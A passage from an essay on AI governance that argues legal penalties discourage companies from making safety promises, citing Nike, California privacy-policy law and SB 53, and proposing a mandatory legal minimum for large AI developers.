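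### Do penalties make companies promise less?

A legal penalty makes a company more likely to keep a promise but less likely to make one. Suppose a promise to pause would bring a company trust worth $50 million, and its managers see a 10% chance that they will have to break it. They would make the promise if the fine for breaking it were $1 million, because the expected penalty would be only $100,000, but not if the fine were $900 million, because the expected penalty would be $90 million.

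Nike's conduct fits this prediction. After the California court ruled against it, the company withheld its next corporate responsibility report and did not publish another until 2005, even though no court had found that it lied. Nike may have wanted to avoid embarrassment as well as lawsuits, but it gave the ruling as its reason.

Privacy policies suggest what happens when the law requires companies to disclose their practices. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to publish a privacy policy and follow it. Companies complied, but many wrote long policies that reserve broad rights to use people's data. The law made privacy policies common and fairly accurate, but it did not make them protect users.

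SB 53 could have the same effect on safety frameworks, since it requires companies to publish them but lets the companies decide what to promise. The separate compliance documents are an early sign of this effect. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but this is weaker evidence because the company gave other reasons and had already published a separate compliance document.

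The remedy is to set a legal minimum, so that a company can't reduce its duties by promising less. The EU comes closer to this than California, because Meta's refusal to sign the code did not release it from the Act. A legislature could require every large developer to test for a short list of dangers, keep its models secure and admit an outside auditor, with fines large enough to deter violations. For promises beyond that minimum, it could punish lies and secret breaches but let companies change their rules after several months' public notice. A company could still try a stricter rule, and employees, customers and legislators would have time to respond before it dropped the rule.
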